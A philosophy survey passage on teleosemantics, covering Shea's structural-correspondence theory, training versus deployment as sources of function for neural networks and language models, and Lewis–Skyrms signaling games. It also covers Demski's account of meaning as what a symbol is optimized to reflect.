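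Suppose dust on a sensor now makes r read 10 too high. At 60 cm, r is 70 and δ is zero, so the machine stops 10 cm short of the power source. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresents the machine's position. If an earthquake had assembled the same machine by chance, and it had not yet recharged, there would be no reason to call 60 cm the wrong place to stop. On Shea's theory, its behaviour could count as success or failure soon after its first recharge.

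Shea accepts that the content of t is still indeterminate between the position of a power source and the position of something worth reaching. The quantity t correlates equally well with both, and nothing the machine does depends on the difference. For harder cases, he suggests testing how much the system's success changes when each correlation is strengthened or weakened. Making r follow the machine's position more closely should help the machine more than making r follow the brightness more closely.

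### The map in a rat's brain

Structural correspondence is the relation between a good road map and a country. If one dot on the map is closer to a second dot than to a third, the same is true of the towns. Shea gives a definition that also covers relations other than distance. Let V be a relation between parts of a system, and H a relation between things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if we can pair each part v with a thing f(v) so that, for every two parts,

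V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

In other words, the inner relation holds between two parts exactly when the outer relation holds between the things we have paired with them.

On its own, this condition rules out almost nothing. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation between the calls that matches this order, but vervets don't compare the calls in this way, and there is no evidence that they learn anything about height from the calls. We could define such a relation between any three objects, such as coins. Shea therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the inner relation, that the outer relation matter to the system's task, and that the correspondence help explain how the system performs it.

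His main example is the place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a certain part of its surroundings. One might fire only in the top right corner of a box, and another halfway down the left side. A scientist can work out where the rat is from a large enough group of these cells, but so far this shows only that their firing correlates with the rat's location. A rat could use one cell to learn that there is a lever worth pulling in the corner without using any relation between cells, and the cells are not arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the box.

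The map comes from connections between the cells. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because the rat has often moved from one place to the next. When the rat is resting or about to set off, its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes to places where it expects food. The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. Shea simplifies by supposing that the rat runs through several sequences and takes the route with the shortest sequence. In that case the rat finds short routes because cells that activate one another correspond to nearby places, so their co-activation represents closeness. If two cells for distant places came to activate each other, the rat would tend to choose a longer route than necessary, and we could explain this by an error in its map.

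This example depends on the neuroscientific claim that the sequences affect where rats go. If that claim turned out to be false, place cells would still correlate with places, but their co-activation would represent nothing.

An apprentice also gets feedback, because the engine runs or fails to run after each adjustment. On Shea's theory, this feedback could stabilize a visual state that helps the apprentice find carburetors, and so make that state represent carburetors. Shea limits his theory to unconscious processes, such as those that guide reaching and navigation, and deliberately leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states. He therefore doesn't claim to have explained the belief that carburetors have gone out of fashion.

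### Training as a source of functions

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. After scoring each case, SmartCredit adjusted its weights to bring its score closer to the assessor's.

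Lucie asks why the number 550 is about her creditworthiness. The bank can show her all the calculations, but they are just arithmetic. With different training data, the same network could have estimated people's political affiliation or their favorite movies. So perhaps the number is about credit because of how the programmers trained the network.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training can confer functions as natural selection does. Weights that reduce errors tend to remain, just as traits that help animals survive tend to spread, so the function of a set of weights comes from its role in reducing error. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in a direction that lowers the error, but they think this difference doesn't matter because both processes provide a standard for telling normal performance from abnormal. Dimitri Coelho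 Mollo and Raphaël Millière also treat training as a source of functions in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

Garson's requirement of a population complicates the comparison with natural selection. The usual training method calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, then makes that change. It adjusts a single set of weights, which never competes with other sets. Shea's theory fits this process better because it requires only that feedback helps explain why the system now produces a certain outcome.

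Training also leaves some doubt about content. The programmers compared SmartCredit's output with an assessor's score, not with whether anyone repaid a loan. So the score of 550 could be about Lucie's creditworthiness, or about what an assessor would have thought of it.

The same doubt applies to language models, the systems behind chatbots. In pre-training, developers first train a model to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. They often train it further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to argue that these two stages give a model different tasks.

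Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone has heard. A model asked for the capital answers "Warsaw". If the model has only been pre-trained, it has succeeded, because pre-training favors likely text whether or not it is true, and most people would still write "Warsaw". Williams thinks that a model further trained on human ratings has failed, because the raters favored answers that were true and made sense.

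But the raters could only reward answers they believed, so training would have discouraged a true answer that no rater believed. Truth therefore affected the training only because the raters' beliefs were mostly true. Under Shea's rule, we should prefer the correlation that explains success without help from another one, and here that seems to be the correlation with what raters accept. Williams could reply that the raters were checking for truth, but then the content would depend partly on the raters' intentions.

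### Functions from how people use a system

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that an AI system's functions come from people's purposes instead of its training. (Etiological functions depend on history.) A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if its training rewarded only likely text.

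An obvious objection, which Hurshman raised in 2024, is that engineers don't know what most of the parts inside a neural network do. They can hardly have intended a part to do something that they have never thought of. The abstract answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Modern research has traced this to minerals in the concrete that form plate-like structures and make it resist fractures. The Romans had no idea that these structures existed. The argument is as follows:

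1. The Romans made the concrete to withstand seawater, so withstanding seawater is its function.
2. The minerals contribute to this by forming the plates.
3. Forming the plates is therefore a function of the minerals, although no Roman intended it.

The parts of a neural network can get functions in the same way. Suppose people use a chatbot to answer questions about geography, and a pattern of activity inside it helps by carrying information about which city is the capital of which country. The pattern then has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so. The table compares the possible tasks in the Polish case.

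| Source of the model's task | The task | Is "Warsaw" a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | Continue text as people would | Yes |
| Human ratings, if they reward truth | Give true answers | No |
| Human ratings, if they reward what raters believe | Give answers that raters accept | Yes, until the raters hear the news |
| Use as a geography assistant | Name the actual capital | No |

The concrete example shows that a purpose for a whole object can give functions to parts that nobody understands. It is less clear whether a part that doesn't work has a function. In a bad batch of concrete, the minerals might never form plates and so contribute nothing to its strength. On the definition as it stands, they would then have no function to fail at. Cummins's definition had the same problem with a heart that can't pump. According to the abstract, a malfunctioning part fails to make its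 characteristic contribution. But we would have to look at other batches to find out what these minerals characteristically contribute, and for a part of a network we would probably look at what it did earlier. This brings back some of the history that deployment functions were meant to avoid.

People can also use the same system for different purposes. One person might use a chatbot to check facts, while a novelist uses it to write lines for a character who is bad at geography. The same inner activity could then have different contents for each user. Defenders of deployment functions can probably accept this, since the same stone can be a paperweight in one room and a doorstop in another.

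The abstract mainly argues that deployment functions suit interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work inside. Researchers usually want to know why a system succeeds or fails at what people now use it for, whatever its training rewarded. This is a good reason to judge errors by current purposes. But to explain why a network contains a certain pattern, you need to know how it was trained. Deployment functions also depend on what people already intend, so they give a network content only in the way that a printed map has content.

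### Cities or words

A language model that handles only text raises a further problem, whichever source of functions we choose. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which and eventually sends convincing replies of its own. The islanders use one signal to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never encountered one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus doesn't understand what the signals mean, and that a language model is in the same position.

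Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what lies behind the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. Others point to structural correspondence, which doesn't require direct contact with the things represented. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models arrange color words somewhat as people arrange colors by similarity. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe, a small separate program, can learn to predict the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs.

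A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that the signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the brain must process them further before it can use that information.

Williams adds that the match between activations and the world could be a side effect of learning patterns in text. People write about similar colors in similar ways, so a model that exploited only these patterns would also end up with an arrangement of activations that matched the colors. To show that a model represents the world, we need evidence that its processing depends on this inner structure and that the model succeeds because the structure matches the world, not just patterns in text.

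Some evidence suggests that models do depend on such structures. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that, in certain layers, language models turn a country into its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. They took the list that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while a model was processing other countries. Given "China", for example, the model then produced "Beijing". Sometimes the list only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

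Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the match with real geography matters. They shifted a model's activations for a city towards or away from those that fit its actual coordinates. Shifting them away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, and shifting them closer helped slightly. Williams thinks that, because the models had only been pre-trained, the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how true. He also points out that they didn't compare geography with patterns in text.

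He suggests an experiment that would make this comparison. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people may well mention Australia with Sydney more often. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the cities usually mentioned with each country, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. The experiment would apply Shea's test to structural correspondence.

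### A model of a board game

An older experiment used a world simple enough to check completely, the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the game. The model was given neither the board nor the rules, but the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, and that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

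The probes might have learned the rules and computed the board themselves from activations that stored only the list of moves. So the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. For example, they might alter the part that a probe used to identify a square as black, so that the probe now identified it as white. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the activations must be doing more than storing the moves of a real game. The model also did equally well on games that started with one of the four possible opening moves after the researchers had excluded all such games from its training.

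Shea's theory can explain why these activations are about the position on the board. The model's task is to predict legal moves, which depend on the position, so the correlation between the activations and the position directly explains the model's success. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are like a grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. Tracking the position may just be a good way to track which sequences are allowed, and it doesn't show that a model can represent physical things outside its text.

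### Models that resemble one another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared models of different designs, including some that process images and others that process text. If two models each respond to a cat and a dog with similar activations and to a truck with very different ones, their activations are aligned, whether the inputs are pictures or words. The individual numbers need not match, because the method compares responses within each model before comparing the models. Huh and colleagues found that alignment increases as models become larger and more capable. They suggest that the models are converging because there is one underlying reality, which any sufficiently capable model will approximate.

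Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this alignment may be due to chance. They prove that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and whatever researchers are looking for. For example, researchers might show a model five pictures, two of which contain animals, and look for a unit that is on for those two and off for the other three. A unit that switches on and off at random has a 1 in 32 chance of fitting. With 10 such units, the chance that at least one fits is about 27%, and with 100 it is about 96%. When they corrected for model size, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some alignment remained, which they take to show that models converge on local structures that are useful for their tasks.

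In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren argue that even genuine alignment would not show what the models represent. It could mean only that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. Alignment is also symmetric, like resemblance, and an image model and a text model can be aligned without either representing the other.

Models can also be aligned in their mistakes. Suppose two models are trained on pictures in which most of the wolves are standing in snow, and both respond to a husky in snow as they do to a wolf. Their activations will match whether the shared state means *wolf*, in which case both models are wrong about the husky, or *animal in snow*, in which case neither is. Landau and Keren suggest deciding between these contents by studying how each model uses the state in its tasks.

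## How meaning arises between senders and receivers

Teleosemantic theories usually start with a producer and a consumer that already work together, like the frog's eye and tongue. They offer less explanation of how a meaningless signal could acquire meaning. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that isolates this problem. A sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals to a receiver, who sees only those signals but can act in ways that affect them both.

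Lewis's players were rational and knew a lot about each other, so they already had thoughts with content. Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection and trial-and-error learning, which means the players can be monkeys or bacteria.

### A game with two states

Imagine a monkey on lookout that sees an eagle half the time and a leopard the other half. It can cough or bark. A second monkey can't see the predator but hears the call, and it either hides in a bush, which works against eagles, or climbs a tree, which works against leopards. Both monkeys get the same payoff:

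| | Hide in a bush | Climb a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 1 | 0 |
| Leopard | 0 | 1 |

The lookout has four possible rules. It can always cough, always bark, cough only for eagles or cough only for leopards. The listener also has four, so there are 16 combinations, and in two of them the listener always does the right thing. In one, the lookout coughs for eagles and barks for leopards, and the listener hides when it hears a cough and climbs when it hears a bark. In the other, the calls are swapped. Lewis called these two signaling systems. They work equally well, and nothing about a cough suits it to eagles, so the meaning of each call is a matter of convention. Once the monkeys use either system, a monkey that changes its rule on its own does worse.

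### How a code gets started

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes how players can learn a code without understanding the game. We can picture the lookout as having an urn for each predator, which starts with one ball for each call. The listener has an urn for each call, which starts with one ball for each act. Each chooses by drawing a ball at random from the matching urn and putting it back. If the act succeeds, each adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn.

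Suppose an eagle appears, the lookout happens to draw "bark", and the listener happens to draw "hide". They succeed, so the lookout's eagle urn now has two "bark" balls and one "cough" ball, and the listener's bark urn has two "hide" balls and one "climb" ball. The chance of success with the next eagle rises from 50% to

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%.

With the next leopard, the chance of success falls to 5/12, or about 42%, because the listener is now less likely to climb when it hears a bark. But a cough is now the better call for a leopard, because it leads the listener to climb half the time, compared with a third of the time for a bark. The lookout will therefore tend to get more rewards for coughing at leopards, so one lucky bark has started to give both calls a meaning. If the lookout had happened to cough at that first eagle, the monkeys would have started towards the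 opposite code.

Skyrms reports a proof that, when there are two equally likely states, this process ends in a signaling system with probability one.

Natural selection can have the same effect on a population. Skyrms models it with the replicator equation,

dp(A)/dt = p(A) [U(A) − U]

where p(A) is the share of the population using strategy A, U(A) is that strategy's average payoff, and U is the average payoff in the whole population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, and it spreads faster the more it earns.

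Suppose there are separate populations of lookouts and listeners, and every monkey uses one of the two perfect codes. In the first code, a cough signals an eagle. If 60% of the lookouts and 70% of the listeners start with that code, a lookout using it succeeds with 70% of listeners, and a listener using it succeeds with 60% of lookouts. The average payoff in each population is 0.54.

| | Share | Payoff | Rate of change |
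|---|---|---|---|
| Lookouts, first code | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.54) = 0.096 |
| Lookouts, second code | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.54) = −0.096 |
| Listeners, first code | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.54) = 0.042 |
| Listeners, second code | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.54) = −0.042 |

If we treat these rates as the change over one generation, the first code rises to 69.6% of lookouts and 74.2% of listeners. Each increase makes the code more valuable to the other population, so it keeps spreading. In this model, the first code takes over whenever its two starting shares add up to more than 100%, and the second takes over when they add up to less. If both shares are exactly 50%, nothing changes, but the slightest imbalance starts one code spreading.

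In this example, the monkeys start with sensible rules. Artiga reports in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* that selection also leads almost any starting population to a signaling system when every possible rule is present, if there are only two states, both equally likely.

### Codes that stop halfway

Now suppose that 90% of the predators are eagles. Listeners who ignore the calls and always hide are right 90% of the time. If half the lookouts always cough and the other half always bark, a listener who starts responding to the calls will hide half the time, whatever the predator is, and will be right only 50% of the time. A few lookouts with informative calls can't make up for this loss. When eagles and leopards were equally common, listeners who ignored the calls were also right only 50% of the time, so they lost nothing by starting to respond to them.

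In a pooling equilibrium, the calls carry no information and the listeners ignore them. According to Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, when some states are more probable than others, selection sometimes leads to a signaling system and sometimes to pooling, and pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities become more unequal.

With three states, a population can also get stuck with a partial code. Suppose the monkeys also meet snakes and have a third call, a chirp, and a third act, searching the ground. All three predators are equally common. The lookouts cough for both eagles and leopards, and they use barks and chirps interchangeably for snakes. The listeners hide or climb at random when they hear a cough and search the ground when they hear a bark or a chirp, so they do the right thing two times out of three.

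The lookout and the listener could do better by reserving the chirp for leopards, but neither gains by changing first. If the lookout chirps at a leopard, the listener still searches the ground. If the listener climbs a tree on hearing a chirp, it makes a mistake, because so far only snakes have prompted chirps.

In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) found that urn learners can get stuck in partial communication when there are more than two states, and that this is more likely when the states are not equally likely. Some learning rules that also punished failure or added random changes made it less likely. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) showed that natural selection also has a positive probability of leading to partial communication. So even players with identical interests may not develop a perfect code.

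A mismatch between the number of signals and the number of states causes less trouble in Skyrms's simulations. With three signals for two states, learners always communicated efficiently, often by keeping two signals as synonyms. With two signals for three equally likely states, they always reached the highest possible success rate, two out of three.

### Measuring what a signal means

Skyrms thinks that we can describe the content of these signals using only information theory. The informational content of a signal M is a list with one entry for each state S:

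log₂( P(S given M) / P(S) )

An entry is positive if the signal raises the state's probability and negative if it lowers it. An entry of 1 means the probability doubles.

Suppose again that eagles and leopards are equally common, but the lookout sometimes confuses them in poor light, so that when it coughs there is an eagle 75% of the time and a leopard 25% of the time. The entry for eagles is log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585, and the entry for leopards is log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1. The content of a cough is therefore the list ⟨0.585, −1⟩.

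The amount of information in the cough is the average of the entries, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.75 × 0.585 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.189 bits. If barks are equally reliable, this is also the mutual information between the predators and the calls. A state that the signal rules out gets an entry of minus infinity. Skyrms treats ordinary statements as signals of this kind, because each statement allows some possible states and excludes the rest.

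Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects to listing changes in probability and prefers to list the new probabilities themselves. A monkey deciding whether to hide needs to know how likely an eagle is now, and it gains nothing from also knowing how much that probability has changed. On his view, the content of the cough would be ⟨0.75, 0.25⟩. We can then measure how far a signal is from the truth by taking −log₂ of the probability it gives to the actual state. The cough is 0.415 bits from the truth if there is an eagle and 2 bits if there is a leopard.

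### Misleading signals that are never false

Suppose the lookout coughs and the predator is a leopard. Skyrms calls this misinformation because the cough raises the probability of an eagle when there isn't one. But on his account the cough isn't false, because its content includes a 25% chance of a leopard, just as a forecast of a 25% chance of rain isn't false if it rains.

A cough rules out leopards altogether only if lookouts never cough at leopards, so a cough that ruled them out couldn't be false either. Indication in Dretske's strict sense can't be false for the same reason. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch concludes that Skyrms's account can't handle misrepresentation.

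It is also hard to define a lie on this account. Zack Davis, in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, discusses predatory fireflies that copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. Suppose a tenth of the fireflies that flash are predators, and that mates and predators flash equally often. Once the males have adapted to this, a flash leaves the probability of a predator at one tenth, and both entries in Skyrms's list are zero. The flash doesn't move any probability in the wrong direction, so it contains no misinformation, even when a predator uses it to lure a male.

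We could add a third state in which there is no firefly nearby. A flash would then make each of the other two states, mate and predator, more likely. A predator's flash would therefore be misinformation, but so would a mate's.

Demski also argues that we can't define lying if a signal means whatever we can infer from it. He later proposes that a signal's meaning depends on what it is optimized to reflect. He adds that inference alone doesn't separate what someone literally says from what they imply. If a dinner guest says it is getting late, you can infer both that it is getting late and that he wants to go home, but he has said only the first.

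### Adding functions to the model

Artiga's solution is to interpret the same models in terms of functions. In the replicator model, lookouts that cough at eagles become common because listeners then hide, which helps both of them. This is just the kind of history that gives a heart its function. On Artiga's account, a signal is a representation if

1. it is an intermediate state between a sender and a receiver,
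2. the sender has the function of producing it when a certain state holds, and
3. the receiver has the function of responding with a certain act.

Artiga adopts Millikan's rule for content, by which a signal represents the state that explains why the receiver's response was useful in the past. Hiding was useful because there were eagles, so a cough means that there is an eagle, and a cough at a leopard is false.

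Skyrms has written that teleosemantics could be added to his theory, but that informational content doesn't need it. Artiga replies that there is nothing to add, because selection is already part of the models. They can both be right. We can calculate a signal's informational content without knowing why anyone uses the signal, but we need to know why it is used to explain why a vervet monkey makes a mistake when it gives the eagle alarm, a cough, in response to a leopard.

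Godfrey-Smith similarly distinguishes uses that maintain a signal from uses that don't. Male fireflies still respond to the flash because it often leads them to a mate. If predators used it much more often, males that ignored it would do better, and the response would die out. We can therefore call the predator's flash deceptive even after the males have adapted to the risk.

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, turn this idea into a measure that they call functional content. It applies only when selection or learning keeps the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to different signals. We first calculate each player's baseline, which is its average payoff when the receiver ignores all signals and does whatever is best on average. For each state S, we then calculate

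x = P(S given M) × (the smaller of the two players' gains over their baselines)

and set x to zero unless both players gain. Finally, we divide each x by their total, so that the results add up to one.

If eagles and leopards are equally common, a monkey that ignores the calls is right half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. If the listener hides when it hears a cough, both monkeys gain 0.5 over the baseline when there is an eagle. When there is a leopard they get nothing, which is below the baseline. The functional content of the cough is therefore ⟨1, 0⟩, or *eagle*, even though there is a leopard 25% of the time when a monkey coughs.

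The choice of baseline can lead to odd results, however. Shea and colleagues give these payoffs for a game with three equally likely states but only two signals, and again both players get the same amount:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The best code uses one signal for states 1 and 2, to which the receiver responds with act 1, and the other for state 3, to which it responds with act 3. A receiver that ignored the signals would always choose act 3 and earn 4 on average. The first signal leads to a payoff above this baseline in state 1, where it is 7, but not in state 2, where it is exactly 4. Its functional content is therefore *state 1*, and the sender seems to say something false whenever it uses the signal in state 2. Yet the players have the same interests and are using the best code they can. If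 the payoff of 4 in the table were 4.1, the content would be *state 1 or state 2*, and the signal would always be true. That difference seems too small to decide whether a signal is false.

Shea and colleagues admit that their definition needs more work, partly because in some games with costly signals, the signals match the states but both players would be better off without signaling. On their definition, these signals have no functional content.

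Birch avoids baselines by suggesting that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, in which each state has its own signal. At that equilibrium, the cough would occur only with eagles, so it would mean *eagle*. But it isn't obvious how this would work for three states and two signals, since the states can't all have different signals.

### When interests conflict

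If the sender and receiver have opposite preferences in every state, informative signals can't last. As Godfrey-Smith explains, the receiver would use any information against the sender, and the sender could exploit any response by the receiver. So at equilibrium, the sender reveals nothing and the receiver ignores the signals.

Many real cases are mixed. Shea and colleagues discuss a mating game in which males are of high or low quality. The table gives the male's payoff first:

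| | Female mates | Female refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Males can put on a display, which lowers the payoff of a high-quality male by 0.25 and that of a low-quality male by 0.5. Suppose that 25 out of 100 males are of high quality. In one possible equilibrium, all 25 high-quality males and 25 of the 75 low-quality males display, and females accept half of the displaying males and refuse all other males.

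A low-quality male then earns an average of 1.5 from displaying, minus the cost of 0.5, leaving 1, the same as he gets by not displaying. Half of the displaying males are high-quality, so a female also gets an average of 1 whether she accepts or refuses them, and nobody can gain by changing strategy.

A display raises the probability of high quality from 25% to 50%. Skyrms's list for it is ⟨1, −0.585⟩, which doesn't rule out either kind of male. But the female gains from responding only when the male is of high quality, so the display's functional content is *high-quality male*. The 25 low-quality males who display therefore send a false signal. Shea and colleagues call this deception if the female mates with the male and attempted deception if she refuses.

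A sender can also take advantage of a receiver without sending anything false. Godfrey-Smith discusses a game from Skyrms's book that we can imagine as a conversation between a financial adviser and a client. The adviser knows which of three equally likely states the market is in. The adviser's payoff comes first:

| | Buy share A | Buy share B | Buy the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
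| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium, the adviser uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, and the client responds by buying the fund. The client would earn 10 instead of 8 if they knew which state it was, but the adviser would then earn only 2. In state 1, the signal raises the probability of state 2 from a third to a half. Skyrms counts this as misinformation and concludes that the adviser is deceiving the client.

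Godfrey-Smith disagrees, as do Shea and colleagues. They think the signal means *state 1 or state 2*, which is true every time the adviser sends it, so the adviser is only withholding information. This seems right, because buying the fund is the client's best response to what the signal means, whereas a female who accepts a low-quality male would have done better to refuse him.

### Senders and receivers inside one head

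Artiga hopes to use these models to explain representations in the brain, where the sender and receiver are parts of the same animal. Neurons don't want anything, so their payoffs can't be things they prefer. But in an evolutionary model, a payoff only has to affect how likely a strategy is to be used again. To apply such a model to the brain, we would need to find the process that keeps some patterns of signaling and eliminates others.

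Godfrey-Smith doubts that the brain has clear senders and receivers. Most neurons respond to some cells and affect others, so we could describe a neuron's firing as either sending a signal or responding to one, depending on how we divide up the network. Artiga answers that neuroscientists already use evidence to decide such questions. On one view of face recognition, the occipital face area detects a face and passes its output to the fusiform face area, which works out whose face it is. On a rival view, the fusiform area first classifies the thing as a face, and the occipital area then analyzes the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which is evidence against the first view.

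## Meaning as what a symbol is optimized to reflect

Unlike vervet monkeys and neurons, people often set out to describe things. Someone who draws a map or answers a question is usually trying to get it right, and Demski (2023) builds a theory of meaning on this idea in *Teleosemantics!*. He proposes that a symbol means whatever some process has optimized it to reflect accurately. Optimizing something here means selecting among its possible forms by some standard. A person choosing words does this, and so do natural selection and the training of a neural network.

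Suppose you sketch the way from the station to your house for a friend. You put the church on the wrong corner, notice the mistake and redraw it. You are choosing lines to match the streets, so the sketch is about those streets. If you also draw the pub on the wrong side of the road and never notice, the sketch is wrong about the pub, because its position was one of the things you were trying to get right.

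The definition fits the frog less well, because selection favored frogs that caught food, and accuracy mattered only as a means of catching it. The definition also doesn't determine whether selection optimized the frog's brain state to reflect food or small dark moving things, so it still needs a rule like Millikan's or Neander's.

### A map that needs no reader

Demski had long thought of beliefs as maps, but the comparison left him puzzled about where their meaning comes from. People can read a printed map only because they already have beliefs, such as that blue lines are rivers. If those beliefs are maps too, they need a reader inside the head, whose own beliefs need another reader, and so on. Philosophers call this kind of explanation a homunculus fallacy, because it explains a mind by putting a smaller mind inside it.

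Demski wanted an account more like a map that draws itself. If an optimizing process can give a symbol its meaning without understanding anything, the regress stops. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, makes a similar point about consumers. The frog's tongue machinery interprets the signal from the eye by acting in a way that works if there is food, without needing a second representation of what the signal means.

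But Demski also says that a map fits its territory when it carries a lot of information that we can decode using a specific intended correspondence. Your sketch has an intended correspondence because you had something in mind when you drew it. We can't rely on what anyone had in mind when we are explaining thoughts themselves, so we would have to find the correspondence in the history of selection or learning, using the theories of function in the earlier sections.

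### Why the map is about the territory

Mutual information between a map and its territory is symmetric, but optimization usually runs in one direction. When you redraw a misplaced church on your sketch, you change the sketch to match the church, even though moving the church would also make them match. According to Demski, the map is about the territory, and not the reverse, because the map is the part being selected.

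The same is true of honest speech. If I tell you that there are six eggs in the fridge, I have counted the eggs and picked the number to match. If I had said "twelve" and then bought six more, my words would have been more like a promise, which has the opposite direction of fit. Demski's definition as it stands covers only descriptions, though we could add that a plan is about whatever it guides us to bring about. The case of the builders who follow the map would still be awkward, because the mapmaker and the builders are each adjusting to the other.

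Demski thinks that we would ideally choose each claim for its own accuracy. A witness who can't remember whether a car was blue or green might say "blue" partly because it keeps her story simple and coherent. Demski feels that this falls short of an ideal of honesty, even though coherence helps listeners follow what we say. He takes it as a sign that "optimizing fit" may be a complicated idea.

### The best-fitting interpretation

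A critic might say that meaning doesn't require optimization, because a map corresponds to its territory whether or not anyone reads it. If we slid a transparent map over the world until it matched as well as possible, the map would be about whatever lay beneath it, and its errors would be the features that still didn't match.

Demski objects that a good match can be accidental. Your sketch of your neighborhood might fit a few streets in a foreign town better, but it wouldn't be a sketch of that town. The theory also implies that a map loses its meaning once it has so many errors that no position fits well. He imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who believes she is in London and may have a detailed picture of the streets around her that is entirely wrong. A defender can answer that her years of accurate beliefs about where she was are enough to determine what the picture is about. Demski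 doubts that accurate beliefs must always outweigh the mistaken ones.

Demski also dislikes that the theory makes the meaning of one part of a map depend on every other part. Suppose someone writes a love letter across a map. To find the best fit for the whole sheet, we would have to match the letter's words to streets or count them as large errors. His account lets us treat the marks separately, because the mapmaker chose the lines to match the streets and the letter writer chose the words for another reason.

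Demski objects more generally that correspondence already involves a point of view. Information depends on probabilities, which he regards as subjective, and someone has to decide how to divide the map and the world into matching pieces. A defender could use frequencies instead, like those in the barometer table, but would still need a reason to count those days and not others.

### Lies and misused words

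Lies are a problem for Demski's definition. If I tell you "the sun is green today", I haven't chosen my words to match the sun, but they clearly mean that the sun is green. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski (2025) considers two ways to explain this.

We could say that the sentence means what I am trying to make you believe. But then we need to know why your resulting thought is about the sun. If we explain that by what the thought is optimized to communicate, perhaps to your future self, we have to ask the same question about that later thought, and so on. Demski doesn't rule out circular definitions, but he worries that this one would leave meanings too unconstrained.

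He prefers to look at the whole community of speakers. English speakers correct people who misuse "green" and disapprove of lying, and these habits keep the word connected with green things. My lie has its meaning because of this wider process, even though I am working against it.

In his 2023 post, Demski concludes that we shouldn't look for a single meaning in everything people say. For example, Sam wants Ana to stay at home, so he tells her that her hair is a mess when it is perfectly tidy. She knows him well enough to see through this. We can then distinguish several things that we might call the meaning of his remark:

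| Kind of meaning | Sam's remark |
|---|---|
| What Ana can infer | Sam wants her to stay at home |
| What Sam is trying to make her believe | Her hair is a mess |
| What Sam is trying to represent accurately | Nothing |
| What the words mean in English | Her hair is a mess |

Demski defines lying as trying to give your audience a belief that differs from your own, so Sam's remark is a lie even though Ana doesn't believe it.

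Misused words show that meaning can depend on which optimizing process we consider. If Demski keeps saying "wire" when he is talking about a hose, he means a hose, because he is choosing the word to match hoses. But "wire" still doesn't mean *hose*, because other English speakers maintain a different use and have more influence on the word than he does.

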